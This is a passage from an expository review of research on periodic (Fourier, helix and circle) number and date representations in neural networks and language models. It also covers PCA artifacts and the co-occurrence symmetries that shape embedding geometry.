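A dense spectrum is weak evidence that a network runs a complicated algorithm, because a simple algorithm can look dense in the wrong basis. To check for this, researchers can build a network with a known solution, such as the explicit weights of Doshi and colleagues, and compute its spectrum in the same basis. If that spectrum is also dense, they can't use the spectrum to judge how complicated the trained network is.

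The opposite risk is trying many bases and keeping the sparsest. Sorting 112 random numbers so that their ranks follow a wave puts about 90% of their variance at one frequency, although the numbers contain no pattern. Nguyen's result is much less vulnerable to this problem because the task determined the order in advance and the same order works for hundreds of neurons. Choosing a different generator would not make the spectrum sparser, because each of the 48 generators for 113 gives the same spectrum with its frequencies renumbered.

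However, Nguyen compared only two orders. Random reorderings would show how high the Gini coefficient can get by chance. A network trained on addition would also be a good control, because its sparse spectrum should become nearly flat in logarithmic order. Researchers who search among candidates, as Stander and colleagues did with subgroups, can run the same search on random weights, or choose the basis using one network and test it on another. These precautions matter more outside arithmetic, where no multiplication table determines the basis. Some researchers now derive groups from symmetries in the statistics of text, though.

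## 2024 to 2026: periodic number representations in pretrained language models

Many pretrained language models add small numbers reliably, even though they learned to predict ordinary text and nobody gave them a procedure for arithmetic. Since 2024, researchers have found that these models represent numbers partly as waves whose periods fit the decimal system. They have borrowed methods from the modular-addition studies to find out what the waves do. The problem is harder than in those studies because ordinary addition doesn't wrap around and the same weights also serve many other tasks. Researchers largely agree that the waves exist, but not on how a model adds two numbers.

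### The spectrum of the number tokens

Llama 3's tokenizer (the program that cuts its text into tokens) has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999. Stacking these tokens' embeddings in numerical order gives a table $E$ with 1,000 rows and one column per hidden dimension. The DFT runs down each column, so the ordered axis is numerical value. Summing the power over all columns gives one spectrum, $P[k]=\sum_j|X_j[k]|^2$, where $X_j$ is the DFT of column $j$.

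A wave of period 10 completes 100 cycles over the 1,000 numbers, so it appears at $k=100$. Period 5 appears at $k=200$ and period 2 at $k=500$. Each wave completes a whole number of cycles, so its power doesn't leak into neighbouring frequencies. The low frequencies are harder to interpret, because the jump from 999 back to 0 adds power there.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, computed the Fourier spectrum of the number embeddings in GPT-2-XL, which has single tokens for the numbers up to 520. The spectrum had spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and the embeddings of other pretrained models had similar ones. A single pattern tied to the last digit could produce all four spikes. Any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit repeats every ten numbers, so its DFT can have power only at periods 10, 5, 3.3,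 2.5 and 2, apart from the average.

The spikes also depend on how many numbers go into the transform. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a spike at period 2 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, with 360 numbers but not with 361. With an odd number of samples, no wave in the DFT has a period of exactly 2. The peak from a perfectly alternating pattern would then be only 64% as high and would spread over the neighbouring frequencies. This leakage explains at least part of the loss. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this sensitivity a limitation and treat the spectrum as preliminary evidence.

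### 36 + 59 as a size and a remainder

Zhou and colleagues propose that a model finds a sum by combining an estimate of its size with its remainders after division by small numbers. For 36 + 59, slow waves raise the logits of all numbers near 95, while fast waves do the same for all numbers with the right remainders. The last digits 6 and 9 add to 15, so the answer ends in 5, which makes it odd and divisible by 5. That leaves 85, 95, 105 and so on, and a size estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to choose 95.

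Suppose that a model gives every candidate $c$ the score

$$\sum_T\cos\frac{2\pi(c-95)}{T},\qquad T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100.$$

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 or 100 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The right answer scores 2.88 higher than its immediate neighbours but only 0.19 higher than the numbers ten away. A model that adds in this way should mostly make errors of exactly 10, and GPT-J does. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 46% of its wrong numerical answers were too low by 10 and 28% were too high by 10. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits required a carry, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the model fails to carry a one.

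Zhou and colleagues found that the errors GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made on their addition problems were all multiples of 10, and they suspect that these closed models use Fourier features too. The error pattern is weak evidence for this, because a model that added digit by digit would also produce it.

### Filtering the layers of GPT-2-XL

To test the proposed split, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased as short questions. The model reached 99.7% accuracy on unseen sums. They then multiplied the output of each attention and MLP layer by the model's final weight matrix to get that layer's contribution to the logits of the numbers 0 to 520, and took the DFT along those numbers. The attention layers contributed mostly high-frequency components, while the MLPs contributed both high- and low-frequency components.

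For the ablation, they changed each layer's output as little as possible while removing either the slow waves (periods above about 10.4) or the fast ones from its effect on the logits. Accuracy fell as follows:

| Layers filtered | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors also fitted the proposal. Without the MLPs' low-frequency components, the model still got the last digit right but was off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Without the attention layers' high-frequency components, it was off by less than 6.

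Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size and attention layers mainly find the remainders. The claim about size is well supported, because removing the slow band did more damage than removing the fast band, even though the fast band contains at least four times as many waves and removing it changes the model more. It is less clear that finding remainders is mainly attention's role. The model still got 78% of the sums right when attention lost its fast waves, and accuracy fell to 27% only when the MLPs lost theirs too. This suggests that the MLPs supply much of the remainder information when attention does not.

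#### Training from scratch

Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random weights. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its errors were never larger than 2, but its embeddings and logits had no spikes at short periods. A model can thus add fairly well without short-period waves. GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, reached only 54% from random weights. With fixed pretrained embeddings, it reached 100% in all five runs.

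This shows that something in the pretrained embeddings helps, but it may not be their high-frequency Fourier components, because the embeddings also arrange numbers by size. Filtering out those components before training would show whether they are responsible.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that pretraining is crucial for the mechanism. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) qualifies this by showing that models trained from scratch on addition can also develop Fourier structure, depending on the tokenizer. When a sum takes up several tokens, each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, so the model has to solve modular problems and develops circular representations. When the sum is a single token, several strategies work, and the representation varies with the optimiser. The models that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch produced each sum as a single token.

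### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for a formula for the vector that represents a number inside a model. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. Their formula for the vector of the number $a$ is

$$h_a=C\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]^{\top},$$

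with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. As $a$ grows, the first term moves the vector along a straight line, and each cosine–sine pair moves it round a circle. A line and one circle make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and they call the version with four circles a generalised helix. They fit the matrix $C$, which sets the direction and size of every part, by linear regression at each layer.

A close fit would not show that the model uses the helix, so they tested it by activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another:

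1. Run the model on a sum such as 36 + 59 and fit the helix to the vectors for the first number.
2. Run the model on another sum with the same second number, such as 12 + 59, and record the logit for 95.
3. Run the second sum again, but replace the vector for 12 with the helix's point for 36, and record how much the logit for 95 rises.

They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of prompts and compared it with the effect of patching in the whole original vector, its nine leading principal components, or a polynomial fit. The values for GPT-J at the best layer are:

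| Task | Whole vector | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a/5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $1.5\,a$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of $a$ after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix has 86% of the effect of the whole vector for addition, and about two thirds for multiplying by 1.5 or solving the equation. The rest of the effect is unexplained. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, and removing the helix's directions from the vector did about as much damage as removing the whole vector. These percentages measure changes in logits rather than in the number of correct answers, and all the prompts were ones that GPT-J already answered correctly.

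The circle of period 100 is the least certain part. It completes only one turn over the numbers 0 to 99, so a good fit could come from either a repeating wave or a curve that bends round once. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose this period partly because it was strong in the spectrum of the numbers up to 360 and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

#### From two helices to one

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds by combining the helices for $a$ and $b$ into a helix for $a+b$. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token of the prompt. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for $a+b$, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads gave 84% of the effect of patching them all, and patching 11 of the 28 MLPs gave 95% of the effect of patching all the MLPs.

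In patching tests on the last token, the nine-term helix for $a+b$ outperformed 27 principal components at some layers. When the team kept only the most influential 1% of the MLP neurons and replaced the others' activations with their averages, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. Replacing the retained neurons' inputs with fitted waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ preserved roughly three quarters of that performance.

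Kantamneni and Tegmark call this procedure the Clock, but the evidence doesn't justify such a specific name. The Clock and the Pizza both produce waves in $a+b$ but compute them differently, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that combines the waves. The helix for $a+b$ also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. They suggest this may be because Llama's MLPs have a different design.

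"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tests whether GPT-J could add numbers along a line instead of using circles. The paper fits a line that explains 99.7% of the variance in the model's number vectors, then adds numbers by adding their positions on the line. For sums below 100, this gives the right result less than 20% of the time, compared with over 80% for GPT-J. The paper suggests that models use circles because small errors give wrong answers on a line with a hundred closely spaced points, but not on a circle with only ten.

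### Digits on circles

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) began by examining the errors that language models make with numbers. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. When it compared two numbers that differed in one digit, it was right 94% of the time if they differed in the units digit, 97% in the tens and 92% in the hundreds. If the model compared numbers by their positions on a line, its accuracy should have been highest for the hundreds digit, but it was lowest there.

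They therefore trained a separate probe for each digit. For a digit $d$ in base $b$, the probe maps the model's vector to the point

$$\big(\cos(2\pi d/b),\ \sin(2\pi d/b)\big).$$

The probes were trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on 200 others. In base 10, they recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B. Most other bases gave 20% or less, and placing all the numbers on one circle gave less than 1%. Mistral reads each digit as a separate token, which makes its result less surprising. Llama has single tokens for numbers up to 999, so its digits don't come directly from the tokenizer.

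Levy and Geva also intervened on Llama as it processed prompts of the form "375 + 0 =". They turned one digit's circle by half a turn at layer 3, which should change that digit by 5. For example, turning the tens circle should change 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units, and came close in about half. A comparable intervention along a line succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles clearly affect the answer. Levy and Geva suggest that most interventions missed the exact result because the model has other representations of the number or moves some of the information before layer 3.

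The digit circles and the helix are largely two descriptions of the same geometry. The units circle is the helix's circle of period 10. The tens digit changes only every ten numbers, so it moves round its circle in steps, but 97% of the power of this stepped wave is at period 100. The two descriptions differ for numbers such as 39, which is nearer to 40 than to 30 on a smooth circle of period 100 but coincides with 30 on a stepped circle. Patching in each version for such numbers would show which one the model uses.

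### Heuristics and lookup tables

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion by studying single neurons. They examined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, mainly the 8B model. They first used patching to find the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic. When they replaced all other activations with averages, the right answer's normalised logit stayed at 96% of its usual level.

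Within those parts, about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late MLPs were enough for good performance. Each neuron tended to respond to a simple pattern in the inputs or the result. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such heuristic. A match required an overlap of at least 60% between the prompts that activated the neuron and the prompts that fitted the heuristic.

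When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy fell from 95% to 66% on prompts to which the heuristic applied, and fell less on other prompts. Accuracy also fell more when they removed neurons from all the heuristics that fitted a given prompt than when they removed the same number from heuristics that didn't. They conclude that the models combine many small contributions from a "bag of heuristics", rather than using an algorithm or a memorised table of answers.

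This account also explains some failures. When Llama answered a prompt wrongly, its heuristic neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support, even though more of them applied than on prompts it answered correctly. This difference in support was too small to predict well which sums will fail. The rules are also categories that people chose, and the team couldn't recognise a pattern in the remaining 9% of the important neurons.

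Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. They found that it adds using a circuit that combines estimates of size with lookup tables of memorised facts. For 36 + 59, the table entry for last digits 6 and 9 would give a last digit of 5, and the size estimate would then select 95. Zhou and colleagues proposed the same split between approximate size and last digit, but with fast waves instead of a lookup table supplying the last digit.

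#### Where the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from describing the mechanism at different levels. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave of period 2, and a neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 can be written as a sum of mostly slow waves. A table entry for a pair of last digits can depend on the circles of period 10. In every account, each signal supports many candidate answers, and only the right answer gets support from nearly all the signals. Nikankin and colleagues accept the Fourier features as part of the mechanism and argue that many heuristics build on them.

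The accounts conflict over the middle of the computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark claim that GPT-J builds a single representation of the sum and that later layers read the answer from it. If the heuristics are independent, no such representation is necessary, because each neuron can map a pattern in the inputs directly to a set of answers. Late neurons that respond to a range of results fit both accounts, since they could be reading a sum that earlier layers computed.

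The strongest evidence for the two accounts also comes from different models. Kantamneni and Tegmark worked mostly on GPT-J and Nikankin and colleagues mostly on Llama 3 8B, and the helix for the sum is least convincing in a Llama model. Each account may therefore be right about the model it was mainly tested on. To test this in Llama, researchers could replace the middle layers' representation of one sum with that of another and check which sum the late heuristic neurons respond to.

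### Probes made of waves

Earlier probes had recovered the approximate value of a number from a model's vectors but rarely the exact one, which suggested that the models represent numbers imprecisely. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, argue that the probes were at fault because they assumed a straight line. Their own probe scores all the numbers from 0 to 999 for an embedding $x$ as

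$$f(x)=(W_{\text{out}}S)^{\top}(W_{\text{in}}x),$$

where training sets $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, and $S$ is a fixed table that gives each number its own list of sine and cosine values. A model has only one embedding per number, so the probe must identify numbers that it never saw in training. The waves make this possible, because they determine where a missing number should lie.

The probe was almost perfectly accurate for most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models tested. It scored zero on random vectors and on embeddings in shuffled order, so its accuracy depends on the numerical order and not just on the probe's flexibility.

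OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings showed little wave-like structure and the probe did poorly, yet the model got only 0.05% of its additions wrong. Accurate addition therefore doesn't require wave-like embeddings, although the model might still form wave-like representations in later layers.

Kadlčík and colleagues also checked how many arithmetic errors involved numbers that the probe misread. The share ranged from 0% to 41%, depending on the model and the task, and was at most 8% in the Llama models. Most errors must have another cause. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999, so the team adjusted these four embeddings until the probe read them correctly. The error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. This is direct evidence that the wave pattern matters, but the team describes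 this four-number experiment as anecdotal.

#### The same waves in different models

A follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, October 2025), compared number embeddings across models. Numbers with similar embeddings in one model tended to have similar embeddings in the others, more so than random tokens did. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in every model. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, so the perfect score is partly a result of that choice, but agreement on so many frequencies would still be extremely unlikely by chance.

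They also designed a stricter probe, in which each component is a single wave whose frequency, phase and amplitude the probe learns. It recovered numbers from ordinary sentences with over 90% accuracy in most layers of six models, and a probe trained on one layer of Llama 3.2 1B usually worked on the other layers, except the first and last. Probes trained on bare arithmetic prompts did not transfer well to ordinary sentences, so the findings of the other addition studies, nearly all of which used short arithmetic prompts, may not hold for ordinary text.

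They also intervened on multiplications and divisions that a model had got wrong, moving its activations towards a vector that the probe decodes as the right answer. At the best layer and strength, this corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. They interpret this as evidence that precise waves lead to accurate answers. But the intervention supplies the answer along with the waves, so it mainly shows that later layers can use a vector of this form, not that imprecise waves caused the errors. A model can also have a Fourier spike without a remainder that a probe can decode.

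### Weekdays, months and the length of a line

Some quantities outside arithmetic are cyclic, such as the days of the week and the months of the year. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* that language models place both on circles. A circle suits questions about dates because they involve modular addition. If Monday is at zero, Friday is 4/7 of a turn around the circle. Adding four days makes 8/7 of a turn, which is the same position as 1/7, or Tuesday.

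Engels and colleagues tested their circles by patching as well as by inspecting the geometry. Intervention is especially important for the days of the week because seven points have only three distinct nonzero frequencies, so a spike in their spectrum would be weak evidence of a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark adopted Engels and colleagues' method of replacing a model's vector with a point on a fitted shape.

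Štefánik and colleagues provide separate evidence from their single-wave probe, which they trained on all but one day or month at a time and tested on the one left out. In each of six models, the probe identified 6 of the 7 days and 11 of the 12 months. It always missed Monday and January, the first items in the lists. When the researchers reversed the lists, it missed Sunday and December instead, so the errors come from how the probe handles zero, not from the models. For the words "one" to "ten", which don't form a cycle, the probe identified only 5 to 8 of the 10.

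A model can also use a curve to represent the length of a line of text, even though that length has no cycle. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. Because tokens vary in length, the model has to track how many characters the line already contains. The researchers found that it adds up the token lengths and represents the count as a position on a curve in a few dimensions. Families of features cover the curve, and each feature is active over a limited range of counts, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to particular locations. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to help predict the line break.

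The curve ripples through several dimensions but doesn't close into a circle, because a nearly full line of text has little in common with an empty one. Like the fast waves that help the model add, the ripples can help by keeping neighbouring counts further apart than a straight line of the same overall extent would. But they need not encode remainders, and smooth quantities can produce such curves for statistical reasons unrelated to counting. Intervention can test whether the model uses the curve to count. If it does, moving its vector towards a higher count should make it break the line sooner.

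## 2026: sinusoids explained by data statistics and by PCA

Researchers usually find circles and ripples in a model's vectors with PCA, which can return sinusoids even when nothing in the data oscillates. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved this for random walks in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. They wanted to understand a popular way to visualize training, in which researchers record a network's weights at many steps and plot their path along the first few principal components.

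### Why a random walk looks like a wave

Each step of the random walk goes in a new random direction, in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, so the steps are almost perpendicular to each other. If each step has length one, the squared distance between the positions at times $s$ and $t$ is close to $|s-t|$, by Pythagoras' theorem. Two positions ten steps apart are about as far from each other at the start of the walk as at the end.

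Let $u_t$ be the walk's coordinate along one principal component at time $t$. Because each position is a sum of independent steps, the components of a long walk approximately satisfy

$$-u_{t-1}+2u_t-u_{t+1}=\mu\,u_t ,$$

and the variance along a component is proportional to $1/\mu$. A cosine solves this equation, because the sum of its values one step before and one step after any point is a fixed multiple of its value at that point:

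$$u_t=\cos\frac{\pi k t}{n},\qquad \mu_k=2\Big(1-\cos\frac{\pi k}{n}\Big)\approx\frac{\pi^2k^2}{n^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps and $k=1,2,3,\dots$ is the component's index. Component $k$ completes $k$ half-cycles and accounts for a fraction $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third.

A plot of the second component against the first is a parabola, since $\cos2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$. Other pairs of components give more complicated Lissajous curves, which a point traces when it oscillates at different frequencies in two perpendicular directions. Every long random walk produces the parabola's bend, so the bend is not evidence that the walk changed course halfway through. In a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the plots closely matched the predicted curves.

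Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then applied PCA to real training runs. For 1,500 steps in the middle of training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the plots were almost identical to those of a random walk. The main difference was extra variance along the first component, as if the weights were also drifting steadily in one direction. A linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10 behaved more like a random walk with a pull towards a centre that grew stronger with distance, and its later components were mostly noise. A smooth curve in a PCA plot of training is therefore weak evidence that the network passed through distinct stages.

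### Phantom oscillations, and two attempts to rule them out

Shinn (2023) gave such patterns the name "phantom oscillations". Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, list their causes as noise, smoothness along a continuum such as time, and small shifts between observations. To see how shifts do this, take a signal $f(t)$ with a single bump and record it many times, each time displaced by a small random amount $\delta$. Each recording is approximately

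$$f(t)-\delta f'(t)+\tfrac12\delta^2f''(t).$$

The first component then resembles the slope $f'$, which has one positive and one negative lobe, and the second resembles $f''$, which has three lobes. The components look like waves of increasing frequency, although every recording contains just one bump. Phantom oscillations typically have a different frequency in each component, and the lower-frequency components explain more variance.

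Kitouni and colleagues had to rule this out for a network that predicts properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The network learns an embedding for each number, and in PCA plots these embeddings form a helix in numerical order. The researchers give two reasons to think the helix is not an artifact of PCA. The first is that the network stayed mostly accurate when they removed all but a few principal components. Phantom components could also pass this test, because the first few components of any smooth curve hold most of its variance.

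Kitouni and colleagues also argue that the structure is richer than smoothness would produce. One of the first three components separates even from odd proton numbers. This pattern flips at every step, which is the highest possible frequency, so in a phantom oscillation it would have the least variance. The even-odd split also has a physical meaning, because protons and neutrons tend to form pairs. When Kitouni and colleagues lengthened the helix, the predicted energies shifted by a constant, and when they widened it, the energies curved more sharply. These interventions are better evidence than the plots that the network uses the helix.

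Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues faced the problem in training runs in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). They trained transformers to predict the next value from examples of a hidden linear rule. Those trained on 16 to 128 different rules first approached ridge regression, a standard method that works for any linear rule, and later specialised in the rules from their training set. In a PCA plot of outputs over training, the models' paths bend towards ridge regression and then turn away.

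Carroll and colleagues warn that turning points like these may be meaningless, and they accept theirs only because other evidence supports them. The models' error on new rules was lowest at about the time of the turn. Models trained on very few rules also went straight to the specialised solution, whereas every path should bend if the turn were only an artefact of PCA. The exact curves still depend on how checkpoints are sampled, since evenly spaced checkpoints gave noticeably different plots from checkpoints concentrated early in training.

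### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles in language models to the text they learn from. Their theory covers word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If $P_{ab}$ is the probability that words $a$ and $b$ occur together, and $P_a$ and $P_b$ are their separate probabilities, the important quantity is

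$$M_{ab}=\frac{P_{ab}-P_aP_b}{\tfrac12(P_{ab}+P_aP_b)}.$$

Each entry in the table is zero when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive when they occur together more often. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that such models learn the table's leading eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's magnitude.

Now number the months from 0 to 11, and suppose that $M_{ab}$ depends only on how far apart two months are on the calendar. January and February then have the same value as December and January. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Each row of the table is the row above shifted by one place, which makes the table a circulant matrix. Write $C(d)$ for the value at a separation of $d$ months, with $C(d)=C(12-d)$, and multiply the table by a wave that completes $k$ cycles a year:

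$$\sum_{b=0}^{11}C(b-a)\,e^{2\pi i kb/12}=\Big[\sum_{d=0}^{11}C(d)\,e^{2\pi i kd/12}\Big]e^{2\pi i ka/12}.$$

The result is the same wave multiplied by the number in brackets, which doesn't depend on the month $a$. So the wave is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is a coefficient in the DFT of $C$. For $k$ from 1 to 5, the sine and the cosine have the same eigenvalue, so together they place month $a$ on a circle:

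$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_k}{6}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi ka}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi ka}{12}\right).$$

The months go around the circle once for $k=1$ and twice for $k=2$. A three-dimensional plot of the first circle and one coordinate of the second has the saddle shape of a Pringle, which earlier researchers had noticed in language models.

The sizes of the circles depend on how fast co-occurrence falls with separation. In Wikipedia the fall is roughly exponential. If it shrinks by a factor $q$ for each month, and the contributions from both directions and from other years are added, then

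$$\lambda_k\propto\frac{1-q^2}{1-2q\cos(\pi k/6)+q^2}.$$

For example, when $q=\tfrac12$, the circles for $k=2$, 3, 4 and 5 have 72%, 55%, 47% and 43% of the radius of the first. The slowest wave therefore has the largest amplitude, and a two-dimensional plot shows a plain circle.

### Years have no next January

Historical years form a line instead of a circle. A year in the middle has neighbours on both sides, but the first and last years have neighbours on only one side, so the table is no longer circulant. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for the exponential kernel $C(\Delta x)=e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$, with the years spread evenly from $x=-1$ to $x=1$. The components are still sines and cosines, but the two ends determine their frequencies. For the sines, the condition is

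$$\tan\kappa=-\sigma\kappa ,$$

where $\kappa$ is the wave's frequency in radians per unit of $x$. The cosines satisfy a similar condition. The amplitude of each component is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\kappa^2}} .$$

With $\sigma=1$, the first three components complete about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles over the whole period. The resulting curve is open, and the higher components add smaller, faster oscillations that appear as ripples.

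The random walk is a limiting case of this result. When $\sigma$ is very large, the kernel is close to $1-|\Delta x|/\sigma$. PCA subtracts the average, which removes the constant 1 and leaves the walk's dependence on $|s-t|$. The first components then complete exactly 0.5, 1 and 1.5 cycles. We therefore can't tell from a rippled curve alone whether it comes from years whose co-occurrence follows a meaningful pattern or from positions that drift apart over time.

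The waves also explain why a linear probe can read a year from a model's vectors even though the vectors lie on a curve. A weighted sum of sines can approximate a straight line, and adding more sines improves the approximation. Karkada and colleagues proved that for evenly spaced points on a circle or line with periodic ends, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of components. A linear probe's success is therefore not evidence that the model stores years along a straight line.

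### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

Karkada and colleagues computed embeddings for 25,000 words from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. The months formed a circle, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open, rippled curve. The frequencies and relative amplitudes roughly matched the theory's predictions, but the absolute amplitudes matched less well. The researchers attribute this mismatch to the simplest version of the theory assuming that the table has no negative eigenvalues, when the real table has about as many negative as positive ones.

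The exceptions help show where the symmetry comes from. "May" was an outlier among the word embeddings because it is also a verb, so the team left it out when computing the principal components. The curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars, which have an unusual number of Wikipedia articles.

The team found similar shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. After the prompt "The month of the year is", the distortion around May faded over successive layers, presumably because the model used the context to rule out the verb "may". Gemma's input splits years into digits, so its vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar, which the symmetry doesn't predict. For the 48 contiguous US states, the main components vary slowly across the map, as they would if co-occurrence depended only on distance. But the researchers first had to discard Gemma's leading component, which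 separates one-token names from two-token names such as New York. They judged the match with Gemma mostly from plots, so this evidence is less exact than the theory.

#### The circle without month pairs

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months depends on co-occurrence between months. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they actually edited the co-occurrence table, setting every entry for a pair of months to the value expected by chance. With 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their similarities closely matched the erased co-occurrences.

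Even without the month pairs, the words that occur with each month carry information about the order of the months. For example, "ski" occurs more often with December than with August, while "beach" occurs more often with August. In a table of just the 12 months and ten seasonal words, with all the month pairs missing, the months again formed a circle. Using the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words did not restore the order.

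To explain this, the researchers propose that each word has a favourite time of year $t_a$ and becomes more or less common as the seasons change:

$$P(a\mid t)=P(a)\,[1+g(t-t_a)],$$

where $g$ peaks at zero. Averaged over the year, the co-occurrence of any two words then depends only on the difference between their favourite times. The eigenvalues for the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, whereas the edit changes only 12 × 12 entries, so in a large vocabulary it hardly affects the leading eigenvectors.

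This result strengthens the statistical explanation by showing that the circle doesn't depend on lists of months. However, deleting the sentences would also remove the months' co-occurrences with "ski" and "beach" in them, which the edited table keeps. The team also didn't retrain a language model, so the experiment shows this only for word embeddings.

### From months to chords and stars

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (October 2026), Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the theory to general groups, since other sets of words can have symmetries besides shifts along a line or round a circle. If every operation in a group leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, the coordinates of the embeddings are entries from the matrices of the group's irreducible representations. For the months, these entries are the Fourier waves. Storan and colleagues checked this case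 on a smaller sample of Wikipedia, where the first four components matched the predicted circles with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled months.

The second case concerns the 24 major and minor triads (three-note chords) in music. Chords can be transposed or inverted, which turns major into minor, and these operations form a group in which the order of combination matters. In 371 chorales by Bach, a table that is unchanged by every operation in the group reproduces 82% of the variance in chord co-occurrence with 19 free numbers instead of 300. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords did nearly as well. The two leading components form the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in which neighbouring chords are seven semitones apart, and the chords lie almost exactly where the theory predicts (0.98).

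As in modular multiplication, the frequency of this wave depends on the chosen order. It is 5 when the chords are in semitone order and 1 when they are in order of fifths. Storan and colleagues found the same circle in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a similarity of 0.91. But they took the predicted similarities from the model's own activations, so this tests whether the activations have the symmetry, not whether the training data caused it.

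Their third case is the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) had found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere when prompted about positions in the sky. If similarity depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of Fourier waves. The three harmonics of degree 1 are the coordinates of a point on the sphere. The five of degree 2 vary twice as fast, and higher degrees vary faster still.

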